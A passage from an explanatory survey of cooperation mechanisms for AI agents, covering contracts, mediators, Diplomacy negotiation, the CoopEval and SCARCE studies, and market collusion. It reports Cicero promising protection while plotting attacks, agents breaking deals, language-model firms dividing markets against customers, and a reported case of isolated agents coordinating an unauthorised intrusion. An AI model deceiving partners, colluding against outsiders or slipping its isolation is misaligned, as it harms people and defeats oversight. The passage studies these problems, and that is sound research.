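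This makes the result efficient but very unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could charge its partner 4 to sign, leaving the proposer with 8 and the partner with 0. The Nash solution would give them 4 each. Designers can limit the size of payments to prevent this, though doing so may reduce welfare. Letting several agents propose is a risky remedy. Christoffersen and colleagues show that an agent may then play wastefully to improve its position in a later negotiation.

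The researchers tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight agents. They wrote the terms for each game, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In Cleanup, the others paid an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, an agent that took an apple with fewer than four others nearby paid the rest up to 10. In a traffic game, an ambulance stuck behind slower cars lost 100 per step and each car lost 1, so the ambulance could pay the cars to hang back.

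With standard reinforcement learning, agents reached the best outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes, but they often failed to do so in Cleanup and Harvest. This is probably because a good contract looks worthless until agents have learned to play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, they imposed random contracts so that agents could learn how to behave under each. They then froze this behaviour and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. Learners would need a similar trial period before voting on a fine.

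With split training, agents in the three larger games earned at least as much in total as a single controller trained to run the whole group. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where agents trained separately did best because they had enough room to stay out of each other's way. The single controller is a weaker benchmark than it seems, because the number of joint actions it has to search grows exponentially with the number of agents. Agents that could give reward to one another but not sign contracts did much worse in most games. A gift does not bind the recipient, so a selfish agent has little reason to make one.

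### Alliances against a third player

Enforcement can also work by restricting actions directly. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) used this approach in games where total rewards are fixed but two players can gain at the expense of a third. They call it an alliance dilemma when the third player's behaviour leaves the other two in a social dilemma. Of 1,000 random three-player games with two actions each, 54% contained an alliance dilemma.

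The main test was a game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips in their own colour. On its turn, a player must give one chip of its own colour to another player or throw it away. After the last turn, the players with the most chips share a prize of 1. If everyone throws chips away, each gets a third. If two players swap chips, they get half each and the third gets nothing. But a player that receives chips and gives none back can win the whole prize.

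Three independent learners soon threw all their chips away. When a program that copied one learner's moves replaced another learner, the copied learner began to give it chips, so the learners could cooperate with a reliable partner but not become one. Hughes and colleagues then let each player offer a contract every turn, naming a partner and an action for each of them. If two offers matched, the software blocked every other action. Two learners that could offer contracts consistently split the prize and left nothing for a third that could not. When all three could offer them, they competed to be in the winning pair.

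The contract solved the dilemma between the two signatories, but the total prize stayed at 1, so an agreement can help everyone who signs it without improving social welfare. Christoffersen and colleagues also point out that agents will sign a contract about actions only if each of them gains from those actions. An agent in Cleanup gains nothing by promising to clean while others eat, but the others can make the promise worthwhile by paying the cleaner.

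Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that agents could break. An agent that signed one had six time steps to do what it had promised, or it received a penalty of 1. Early in training, agents acted almost at random, so they broke most of their contracts, were penalized, and learned not to sign any. The researchers solved this by making agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents then learned to keep contracts, first ones to throw chips away together and later ones to exchange them.

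Agents that could break their contracts still gave fewer chips than agents with unbreakable contracts, and Hughes and colleagues attribute this difference to broken contracts. The penalty was as large as the whole prize, so breaking a contract could hardly have been profitable. More likely, some agents broke contracts because they had not finished learning, or because they had signed too late in the game to fulfil them.

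### Mediators and the right to refuse

A mediator is a trusted program that acts for the agents that delegate to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can be programmed to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect for an agent that delegates alone.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4, 4 | −1, 5 | −1, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
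| Agent delegates | 5, −1 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

An agent earns as much by delegating as by defecting when its partner acts for itself. When its partner delegates, the agent earns 4 by delegating too, but 0 by defecting. It therefore loses nothing by delegating, and no payments are needed.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents instead of programming its rule. The mediator's reward was the sum of the rewards of the agents that delegated to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents learned to delegate about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate when both delegated.

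With three agents, the same goal gives one of them a reason not to delegate. Suppose each agent has one unit to contribute to a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. If the mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate, those two gain 1/3 each. The third gains 4/3 by keeping its unit, but only 1 if it delegates too. A contract that needs everyone's consent avoids this problem, but here each agent decides separately whether to delegate.

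Ivanov and colleagues therefore trained the mediator under two constraints. An agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by acting for itself, and an agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by delegating. When choosing for agent i in a group of delegators C, the mediator maximises

$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j+\lambda_i r_i-\sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j r_j$$

where r stands for long-run reward. The weight λ rises when agent i would do better alone, so the mediator takes more care of it. The weight μ rises when outsider j does better than it would by delegating, so the mediator cooperates less until j joins.

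In the three-agent example, the best mediator contributes for a pair only 75% of the time. The outsider's expected gain then drops to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator came close, contributing 77% of the time for pairs and almost always for all three. The constraints mattered even more in larger groups. On a scale from 0 (no contributions) to 1 (full contributions), groups of ten scored 0.005 with an unconstrained mediator and 0.83 with a constrained one, while groups of 25 scored 0.01 and 0.82.

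The constraint on delegators matters when the largest total requires one agent to lose. Ivanov and colleagues added an option to the Prisoner's Dilemma that gave player 1 a reward of 5 and player 2 nothing. Mutual cooperation paid 2 each, and mutual defection 1 each. The unconstrained mediator chose the added option because it had the largest total, so player 2 stopped delegating and both players ended up with 1. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the added option about 40%. Player 2 averaged about 1.2, just enough to keep it delegating, and the total was about 4.35.

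A longer commitment can replace some of this balancing. Suppose cooperation gives an agent a payoff of -1 in the first round and 2 in the next, while defection gives it 0 in both. The agent refuses to delegate for the first round alone but agrees to delegate for both. In a two-round test of this kind, the agent delegated in the first round 1% of the time when it could choose again each round, and 99% of the time when it had to commit for the whole game.

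These games are small, and Ivanov and colleagues leave larger ones to later work. An earlier paper, *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), tested mediators in Cleanup with two agents and a cooperative policy trained in advance. If only one agent delegated, one type of mediator let both play as they would have anyway, and agents learned to delegate every time. Another type punished the agent that had not delegated, which in theory is a stronger incentive, but agents never learned to delegate to it. Early in training, an agent that delegated usually had a partner that did not, and the punishment left both with low rewards. As with breakable contracts in Gifting, agents learned to avoid harsh enforcement before they could discover its benefits.

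### Deals in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, nothing outside the players enforces a deal. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling more than half of the supply centres. A unit can support another player's unit in an attack, so players gain by coordinating. They negotiate in private before each turn, then reveal their moves at the same time.

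Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, took agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, and added one of two negotiation protocols without training them further. In Mutual Proposal, the only possible deal is a peace treaty for the coming turn, which takes effect if both players propose it. In Propose-Choose, each player can offer every other player a full set of moves for both of them. Each player then picks one offer it has made or received, and two players have a deal if they pick the same one. A greedy offer is likely to lose to other players' offers. The agents compared possible deals by simulating the next turn and applying the Nash bargaining solution, with the expected result of no deal as the disagreement point.

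Kramár and colleagues first made the deals binding. Under Propose-Choose, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not, and under Mutual Proposal they won up to 56% more often. Their advantage grew with the number of players they could negotiate with.

When agents could break deals, those that always kept their word were at a serious disadvantage. One type of deviator simply ignored its agreements. A more sophisticated type assumed its partner would keep the deal and searched for the best response. This second type won two to three times as often as the honest agents.

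Honest agents can defend themselves by refusing to deal with an offender for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but they could still come out ahead when there were many of them. Punishment worked better. After a player j broke a deal, a sanctioning agent i chose the move with the highest value of

$$V_i-\alpha V_j$$

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α was set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance and the offender 30%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The agent picks the second move, giving up three percentage points to cost the offender fifteen. When most players were sanctioning agents, deviators won less often than they did.

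Kramár and colleagues then optimised a deviator against six sanctioning agents. The deviator kept its deals until the immediate gain from breaking one was large and the other agents had become too weak to retaliate effectively. It honoured at least 99.7% of its deals. In games where it broke one, it waited until turn 82 of 101 on average under Mutual Proposal, and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose. It won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents under Mutual Proposal and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose.

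The result shows that players can enforce deals themselves, but it depends on a willingness to punish that the researchers built in. Punishing an offender lowers an agent's chance of winning, so each would rather leave it to the others, as with agents that have to collect their own fines. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is close to an equilibrium but not quite at one, so agents that keep learning could gradually stop punishing. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system as further safeguards.

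Breaches were also easy to identify in these experiments, because each deal was a precise list of permitted moves and everyone could see the moves that followed. People usually negotiate in sentences, which leave more room for vagueness and misunderstanding.

### Cicero and its promises

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that negotiated with people in ordinary English. Its language model was trained on more than 40,000 online games containing 12.9 million messages. A separate planning program predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversation, and chose Cicero's own move. It also chose a move to request from the other player, the one most helpful to Cicero among those the player was likely to accept. The language model turned this pair of moves into a message.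 Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have weakened Cicero's position.

The language model based its messages on the plan. Experts judged 93% of these messages consistent with the planned moves, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games against people but concludes that it has not mastered communication or persuasion. Some of its success therefore probably came from its moves on the board rather than its ability to make deals.

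Meta's researchers wanted Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes that they achieved this. Its examples include a game in which Cicero, playing France, plotted with Germany to trick England. Cicero promised to protect England, then told Germany that the attack could begin. In another, Cicero attacked Russia, breaking an agreement between them.

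Cicero's design helps explain why both descriptions can seem reasonable. It based its messages about the current turn on the move it planned to make, so it was built not to lie about its intentions at that moment. But it recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it played the latest version. Nothing committed it to keeping a promise once a better move appeared. Its planned moves for later turns came from a model that imitated people, who often break promises in Diplomacy. The filters could also hold back messages that would reveal an attack.

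*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, whatever its designers intended. This standard is more useful to an ally deciding whether to leave a border undefended, because an honest statement of intent protects the ally only if the intention lasts until both have moved.

### What an enforcer needs

One objection to contracts and mediators is that they solve the dilemma by assuming a reliable enforcer. The table shows how much each approach requires of that enforcer.

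| Approach | What the enforcer has to see | What it has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal contracts | Everyone's actions, or states that reveal who deviated | Move reward between agents |
| Unbreakable contracts in Gifting | Matching offers | Block all other actions |
| Breakable contracts in Gifting | Whether each agent kept its promise in time | Take reward away |
| Mediators | Who has delegated and what they observe | Act for those agents |
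| Sanctions in Diplomacy | The deal and the moves that followed | Weaken the offender, at some cost to itself |

Imperfect observation need not ruin a contract. Return to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose the enforcer detects a defector with probability q but also mistakes a cooperator for a defector with probability e. Each agent that it flags pays t to its partner. Defecting still gains 1, but it adds t(q − e) to the agent's expected payments, so cooperation is best if

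$$t>\frac{1}{q-e}$$

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.1, a payment above 1.25 is enough. With q = 0.6 and e = 0.4, it has to exceed 5. If the enforcer flags cooperators as often as defectors, no payment can deter defection. In larger groups, the enforcer also has to know whom to charge. In Harvest, for example, a bare patch shows that someone took too many apples but not who took them.

The experiments relax these assumptions only in part. Christoffersen and colleagues gave their agents a limited view of Cleanup and Harvest, but calculated payments from the game's exact record. During play, Ivanov and colleagues let the mediator see only what its delegators saw, but training required every agent's observations and rewards. Experiments with breakable contracts in Gifting and sanctions in Diplomacy show that agents can learn to keep most deals even when they are able to break them, but in both cases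 every breach was visible.

An enforcer that cannot see what happened has to rely on reports, which agents can falsify. A contract that paid agents for reporting their own good conduct would encourage them to lie about themselves, as some donors did in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to detect deception in Diplomacy negotiations, but warns that this knowledge could also help future systems hide deception better.

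Enforcement can fail even when the enforcer sees everything, as it did with the unfunded payments in Rehm's fishery. Contracts between agents with separate owners would face a similar problem, because a real agent has to own what it pays, whereas researchers can subtract any amount from a simulated reward. In the example with a payment of 2, each agent could deposit 2 before the game, but few could deposit the 50 that the general theorem might require.

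Trust is harder to replace. An agent can refuse a contract or a mediator that would leave it worse off, but refusing protects it only from losses. A mediator that secretly worked for one party could give that party nearly all the gains, as long as the others did slightly better than they would alone. Ivanov and colleagues raise the possibility of using cryptography instead of a central mediator. That might stop whoever runs the mediator from changing its rule, but the agents would still have to agree on a rule for sharing the gains.

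## The four mechanisms compared

Most experiments on these mechanisms tested one at a time, each with its own game and measure of success, so nobody can rank their results against one another. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same language models on the same games under several mechanisms, which they believe nobody had done before. They compared reputation and two kinds of enforced agreement, mediators and contracts, with simple repetition. The models voted only to choose a mediator or a contract. The study left out cheap talk because it cannot resolve a single-round dilemma.

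### CoopEval's games and mechanisms

The four games are small:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would get 5 by naming 5, but each gains by going just below the other, and this reasoning leads all the way down to 2.
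- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a trustee decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. An investor whose trustee keeps everything gets 0, and the trustee gets 20.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players hold one unit each. The game multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally, so they get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if none do.

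Under repetition, the same players keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. They see what everyone did in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners change at random every round. In the basic version, players see what their current partner did recently. In the extended version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' earlier partners.

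For the other two mechanisms, each player first writes a proposal. A mediator proposal specifies how a program would act for the players that delegate to it, depending on how many do. A contract proposal specifies payments between players for particular actions. The players then hold an approval vote, each supporting any number of proposals, and the one with the most approvals goes forward. Players can still refuse to delegate or sign.

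Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism if repeated games are likely enough to continue. For basic reputation, the proof covers only a weaker kind of equilibrium. In the strategies they use, players cooperate until someone departs from the plan, then defect. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, even with contracts, because the players can all refuse to sign. Differences between the mechanisms must therefore come from how the models use them.

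The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points. They matched the models in every combination three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for each game are their payoffs converted to the same scale.

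| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Public Goods Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, basic | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, extended | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, these figures are also cooperation rates, because every cooperative choice adds the same amount to the total. In the Trust Game, they measure only how often the investor invested. Once the investor invests, the two players' payoffs sum to 20 whether or not the trustee shares, so the average does not measure how often trustees cheated.

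Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues rank contracts and mediation as the most effective mechanisms, followed by repetition and then reputation. Among the models, they rank the two Gemini versions highest and GPT-4o lowest.

The ranking of the mechanisms changes from game to game. Repetition did best in the Trust Game, while contracts did best by a wide margin in the Public Goods Game. With three players, someone who stops contributing to punish a defector also hurts the third player, whereas a contract can charge only the defector. In the Public Goods Game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as not contributing, whatever the others did.

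Contracts also left some players worse off. In the Public Goods Game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed, though this figure varied widely between repetitions. Such losses don't show up in the group average because payments between players sum to zero.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, though they could not do this for reputation. After 1,000 steps, players achieved 99% of the possible gain under repetition and 100% under mediation and contracts, but only 2% with no mechanism. So the gap between repetition and contracts seems to depend on having weaker models in the population. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes chose at random to "stay unpredictable" after working out which action was best.

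A fifth game, the Stag Hunt, produced almost the opposite ranking. Players only have to coordinate on the better of two equilibria, where each gets a payoff of 5. They averaged 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation, 4.8 with repetition and nearly 5 with basic reputation. Contracts helped GPT-4o and Qwen only slightly or not at all, perhaps because they gave the models more to reason about than the game required.

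### Why reputation came last

The models had an incentive to protect their reputations. Cooperating in this Prisoner's Dilemma lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If other players help only those with a good record, a cooperator can expect to get back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in the next round. But the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected.

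Cooperation under basic reputation fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, even though longer games should make a good record more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly, but this can't explain the decline, since players saw only three past rounds in each case.

Reputation may have scored low in CoopEval because the models had no shared rule for judging behaviour. They saw raw histories, and each had to decide for itself what counted as good. The basic version, like image scoring, also did not show whether a defection was a justified punishment. The extended version did, but the models did even worse with it. Helping was far more common in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, where recipients judged each donor in writing, although help there was worth five times its cost. CoopEval's low score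 therefore applies to records without agreed judgements. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation with an explicit judging rule to later work.

### What coding agents set up for themselves

Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, studied which institutions agents develop without being told to. In each run, five coding agents work on separate tasks. Each task is to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. The agents can compile and test code only on one shared machine, so they have to negotiate for time on it. Each agent starts with 1,000 credits and has 25 minutes for each of up to four tasks.

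In each round, the agents state what place in the queue they want, for how long, and how much they bid. They give their reasons and can exchange private messages. Each agent then casts a ballot ranking the agents, and a scheduler sets the order. The design includes both bids and ballots, and the instructions make bids the main basis for the order. The agents added their own understandings about how to use bids and ballots.

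Kumar and colleagues sorted the behaviour into 21 categories. A language model drafted the list from transcripts and the economics literature, and the researchers revised it. Three language models then judged which categories appeared in each round. A behaviour counts as institutional if the agents devised it themselves and it affects later rounds. Seven of the ten institutional categories are "relational", meaning they depend on ties between particular agents. The other three apply across the group.

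The table gives the percentage of negotiation rounds in one task that showed each behaviour. The last column gives the range across four older or smaller models (Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b).

| Behaviour | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading a concession for a later favour | 19 | 13 | 18 | 21 | 0–4 |
| Forming a coalition | 14 | 10 | 27 | 16 | 0 |
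| Staying loyal to a coalition at a cost | 11 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Protecting a reputation | 30 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Excluding others through a coalition | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Making or citing a rule | 19 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0–2 |
| Following the majority | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0–2 |
| Bargaining over several messages (not institutional) | 17 | 23 | 21 | 15 | 0–9 |
| Letting the shortest job go first (not institutional) | 44 | 32 | 26 | 50 | 14–41 |

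Some of these behaviours affected the ballots directly. One agent proposed breaking ties by task number, and another later cited the proposal as the established rule and voted to match the ballots already cast. Agents also gave up better places to keep earlier deals, and one wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment."

The relationships depended on memory. When GLM-5.3 agents forgot everything after each round, reciprocity, coalitions and concern for reputation all disappeared. GPT-5.6 Luna showed none of these at either a lower or a higher reasoning level. When bargaining was more open-ended, with agents able to revise their bids during a negotiation, the share of exchanges in which they made or cited rules rose from 33% in the first task to 73% in the third. With fixed bids, it fell from 48% to 37%.

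Even where relationships formed, they often gave way to bidding wars later in a run. Extra money did not always give an agent lasting power either. A GLM-5.3 agent with 500 extra credits won first place in 45% of rounds while it still had most of its budget, but in only 11% once less than a third remained. A GPT-5.6 Luna agent with the same extra credits spent more carefully and won 73% of its rounds overall.

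SCARCE shows that these behaviours occur, but it is not yet known whether they help. No model completed a task in the first 25 minutes. Kumar and colleagues have not compared the agents' arrangements with a central scheduler or tested whether agents would punish those who break a deal.

The frequent appeals to reputation in SCARCE don't necessarily contradict CoopEval, where reputation did poorly. SCARCE agents face the same four rivals throughout and can message them privately, so their situation is closer to CoopEval's repetition setting with communication added. The models also differ, and Opus 5, which appealed to reputation most often, is newer than any model in CoopEval.

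### What each device needs

The table compares the four mechanisms. It lists contracts and mediators separately because they enforce agreements that bargaining only produces. The gains are measured in different ways, so their sizes cannot be compared across rows.

| Device | What it changes | What someone must observe or enforce | Best-supported gain | Main failure | Where researchers have studied it |
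|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What agents know and expect | Nothing, but listeners have to act on the messages | Piatti and colleagues: talk reduced overuse of a shared resource by 21% | Shi and colleagues: GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma | Riddles, matrix games, grid worlds, language-model groups |
| Voting | Turns separate choices into one decision | Count the ballots and carry out the result | Grandi: learners elected the Condorcet winner in about 85% of cases | Rehm: only one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation on the poorest lake | Simulated elections, language-model groups, experiments with people |
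| Reputation | How later partners respond to an act | Record conduct and judge it by a shared rule | Zhu and colleagues: written gossip raised helping from about 6% to 86% | Zhu and colleagues: reports by donors about themselves cut helping from 86% to 58% | Matrix games, grid worlds, language-model groups, experiments with people |
| Bargaining | Lets agents choose a division before they act | Run the protocol and carry out the deal | Cao and colleagues: selfish agents got 87% of the joint value with proposals and messages, and 77% with neither | Stastny and colleagues: agents with clashing ideas of fairness scored 0.12 out of 1 | Division games, grid worlds, Diplomacy, language-model markets, experiments with people |
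| Contracts | The payoff for breaking an agreement | See who broke it and move rewards | Tewolde and colleagues: players achieved 80% of the possible gain, and 7% without a mechanism | Christoffersen and colleagues: a sole proposer can keep the whole gain | Matrix games, grid worlds, language-model groups |
| Mediators | Who chooses the action | See who has delegated and act for them | Tewolde and colleagues: players achieved 70% of the possible gain, and 7% without a mechanism | Ivanov and colleagues: agents stay out if a mediator cooperates without them | Matrix games, a grid world, language-model groups |

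The devices that did best in CoopEval also require the most from whoever runs the system. The researchers' software monitored every action, collected every payment and never favoured a player. If an enforcer makes mistakes or charges for its work, contracts lose some of their lead over repetition, which needs no enforcer. CoopEval did not vary the quality of enforcement, so it does not show how much of that lead would be lost.

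Contracts in CoopEval also combine devices. Players proposed terms, voted on them and then had them enforced. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so the group often needed only one good draft. Tewolde and colleagues included the vote because players choosing among several similar contracts might not settle on the same one. They did not measure results without the vote, so it is unclear how much of the 80% comes from it.

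### When agents cooperate against outsiders

Almost none of these measures counts harm to outsiders, such as the customers of sellers that keep prices high. Suppose two firms can both make products A and B, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the amount sold. Firm 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. If they compete, both prices settle at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444. If each makes only its cheaper product, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Together the firms gain about 711, but their customers lose about 889.

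Each firm still has an incentive to break this arrangement, because it could earn another 200 by making a little of the other's product. A contract with a fine above 200 would remove that incentive. The same mechanisms that help players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore also stabilise a cartel.

The costs and prices in this example come from an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024). When costs were unequal, their language-model firms divided the market in all ten runs, although they could not talk to each other. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used this market again with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, paired with themselves and with one another. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

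In the first condition, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored what each firm produced and could issue a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Firms could earn their way back by competing normally. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules and 5.6% of runs with the monitor. The written ban did not reliably reduce it.

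The score behind these figures can miss collusion, so a lower score does not by itself mean that customers paid less. The score measures how far each firm specialises and how much of each product comes from a single firm. If both firms instead made 30 units of each product, prices would still be 70 and each firm would earn 1,500, more than by competing, but the score would show no evidence of collusion. The monitor also looked for firms whose output moved together or stayed unusually similar, so it might have detected this.

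Agents can also work against outsiders even where there is no market. Kumar and colleagues liken two agents taking turns at the front of the queue to bid rotation, in which companies secretly agree who will win each auction. Coalitions also shut out agents with equally good claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents that were supposed to work in isolation had coordinated an unauthorised intrusion into another company's systems in July.

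### From small games to deployed agents

Some researchers conclude that developers should test agents together with the rules they will work under. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to the market experiment, argues that training cannot guarantee good behaviour once agents interact. Agents that each pass a safety test can still drift into collusion, because each is successfully pursuing the goal it was given. The paper proposes a "governance graph", a public set of rules that specifies what agents may do, what a monitor can see, what penalties follow a violation, and how an agent can return to good standing. The graph is meant to make obeying the rules each agent's best choice, whatever its goals.

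Truong, Huang and colleagues make a similar case in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026), a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that evaluations should assess the "model-in-institution". Their proposed tests would vary the model, the task, the resource, the mix of agents, the method of enforcement and the ways to repair a breakdown. They also argue that penalties should be proportionate and reversible and that an agent has to understand why it was punished, so simply adding more punishment is not enough.

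CoopEval gives this view some support. The same six models went from 7% of the possible gain to 80% when the rules changed, so a test without the new rules would have predicted their behaviour badly. Results also varied by model. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning achieved 87% of the possible gain and GPT-4o achieved 24%, so a designer who tested a mediator with only one of them would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

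Predicting what will happen in a new setting is much harder. Under repetition, players in CoopEval achieved 33% of the possible gain in one game and 89% in another, and incentives do not explain all of the difference. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, a player can expect four more rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 point now but can lose 1 in each later round, or 4 in total. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player who names 4 instead of 5 also gains 1 point, but can lose 3 in each later round, or 12 in total. The incentive to cooperate is three times as strong in the Traveler's Dilemma, yet players achieved 36% of the possible gain there and 77% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is simple or common in their training data.

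Results that vary this much between simple games are a weak guide to how deployed agents will behave. Players in CoopEval know everyone's payoffs and choose from at most four actions, whereas deployed agents usually have to guess what others want and may not be able to tell a broken agreement from an honest mistake. SCARCE is closer to real work, but its groups had only five agents, and Kumar and colleagues leave groups that combine different models to later research. The market experiment had only two firms.

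Institutions that work for people may fail for software. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, supports institutional design but points out that people's reputations depend on lasting identities, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. He would therefore hold the operator responsible and keep records of what each agent did. A vote among agents could also add little information, because agents that agree may be copies of one model with the same blind spot.

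Törnberg proposes testing principles drawn from human institutions as hypotheses, using matched populations of agents that differ only in their rules. His example is a scientific journal for research agents. One possible rule would require operators to earn credits by reviewing papers before they could submit their own, which could stop agents from flooding the journal. The rule could also encourage careless reviews or deals between reviewers, so he suggests that the reviews be reviewed too.
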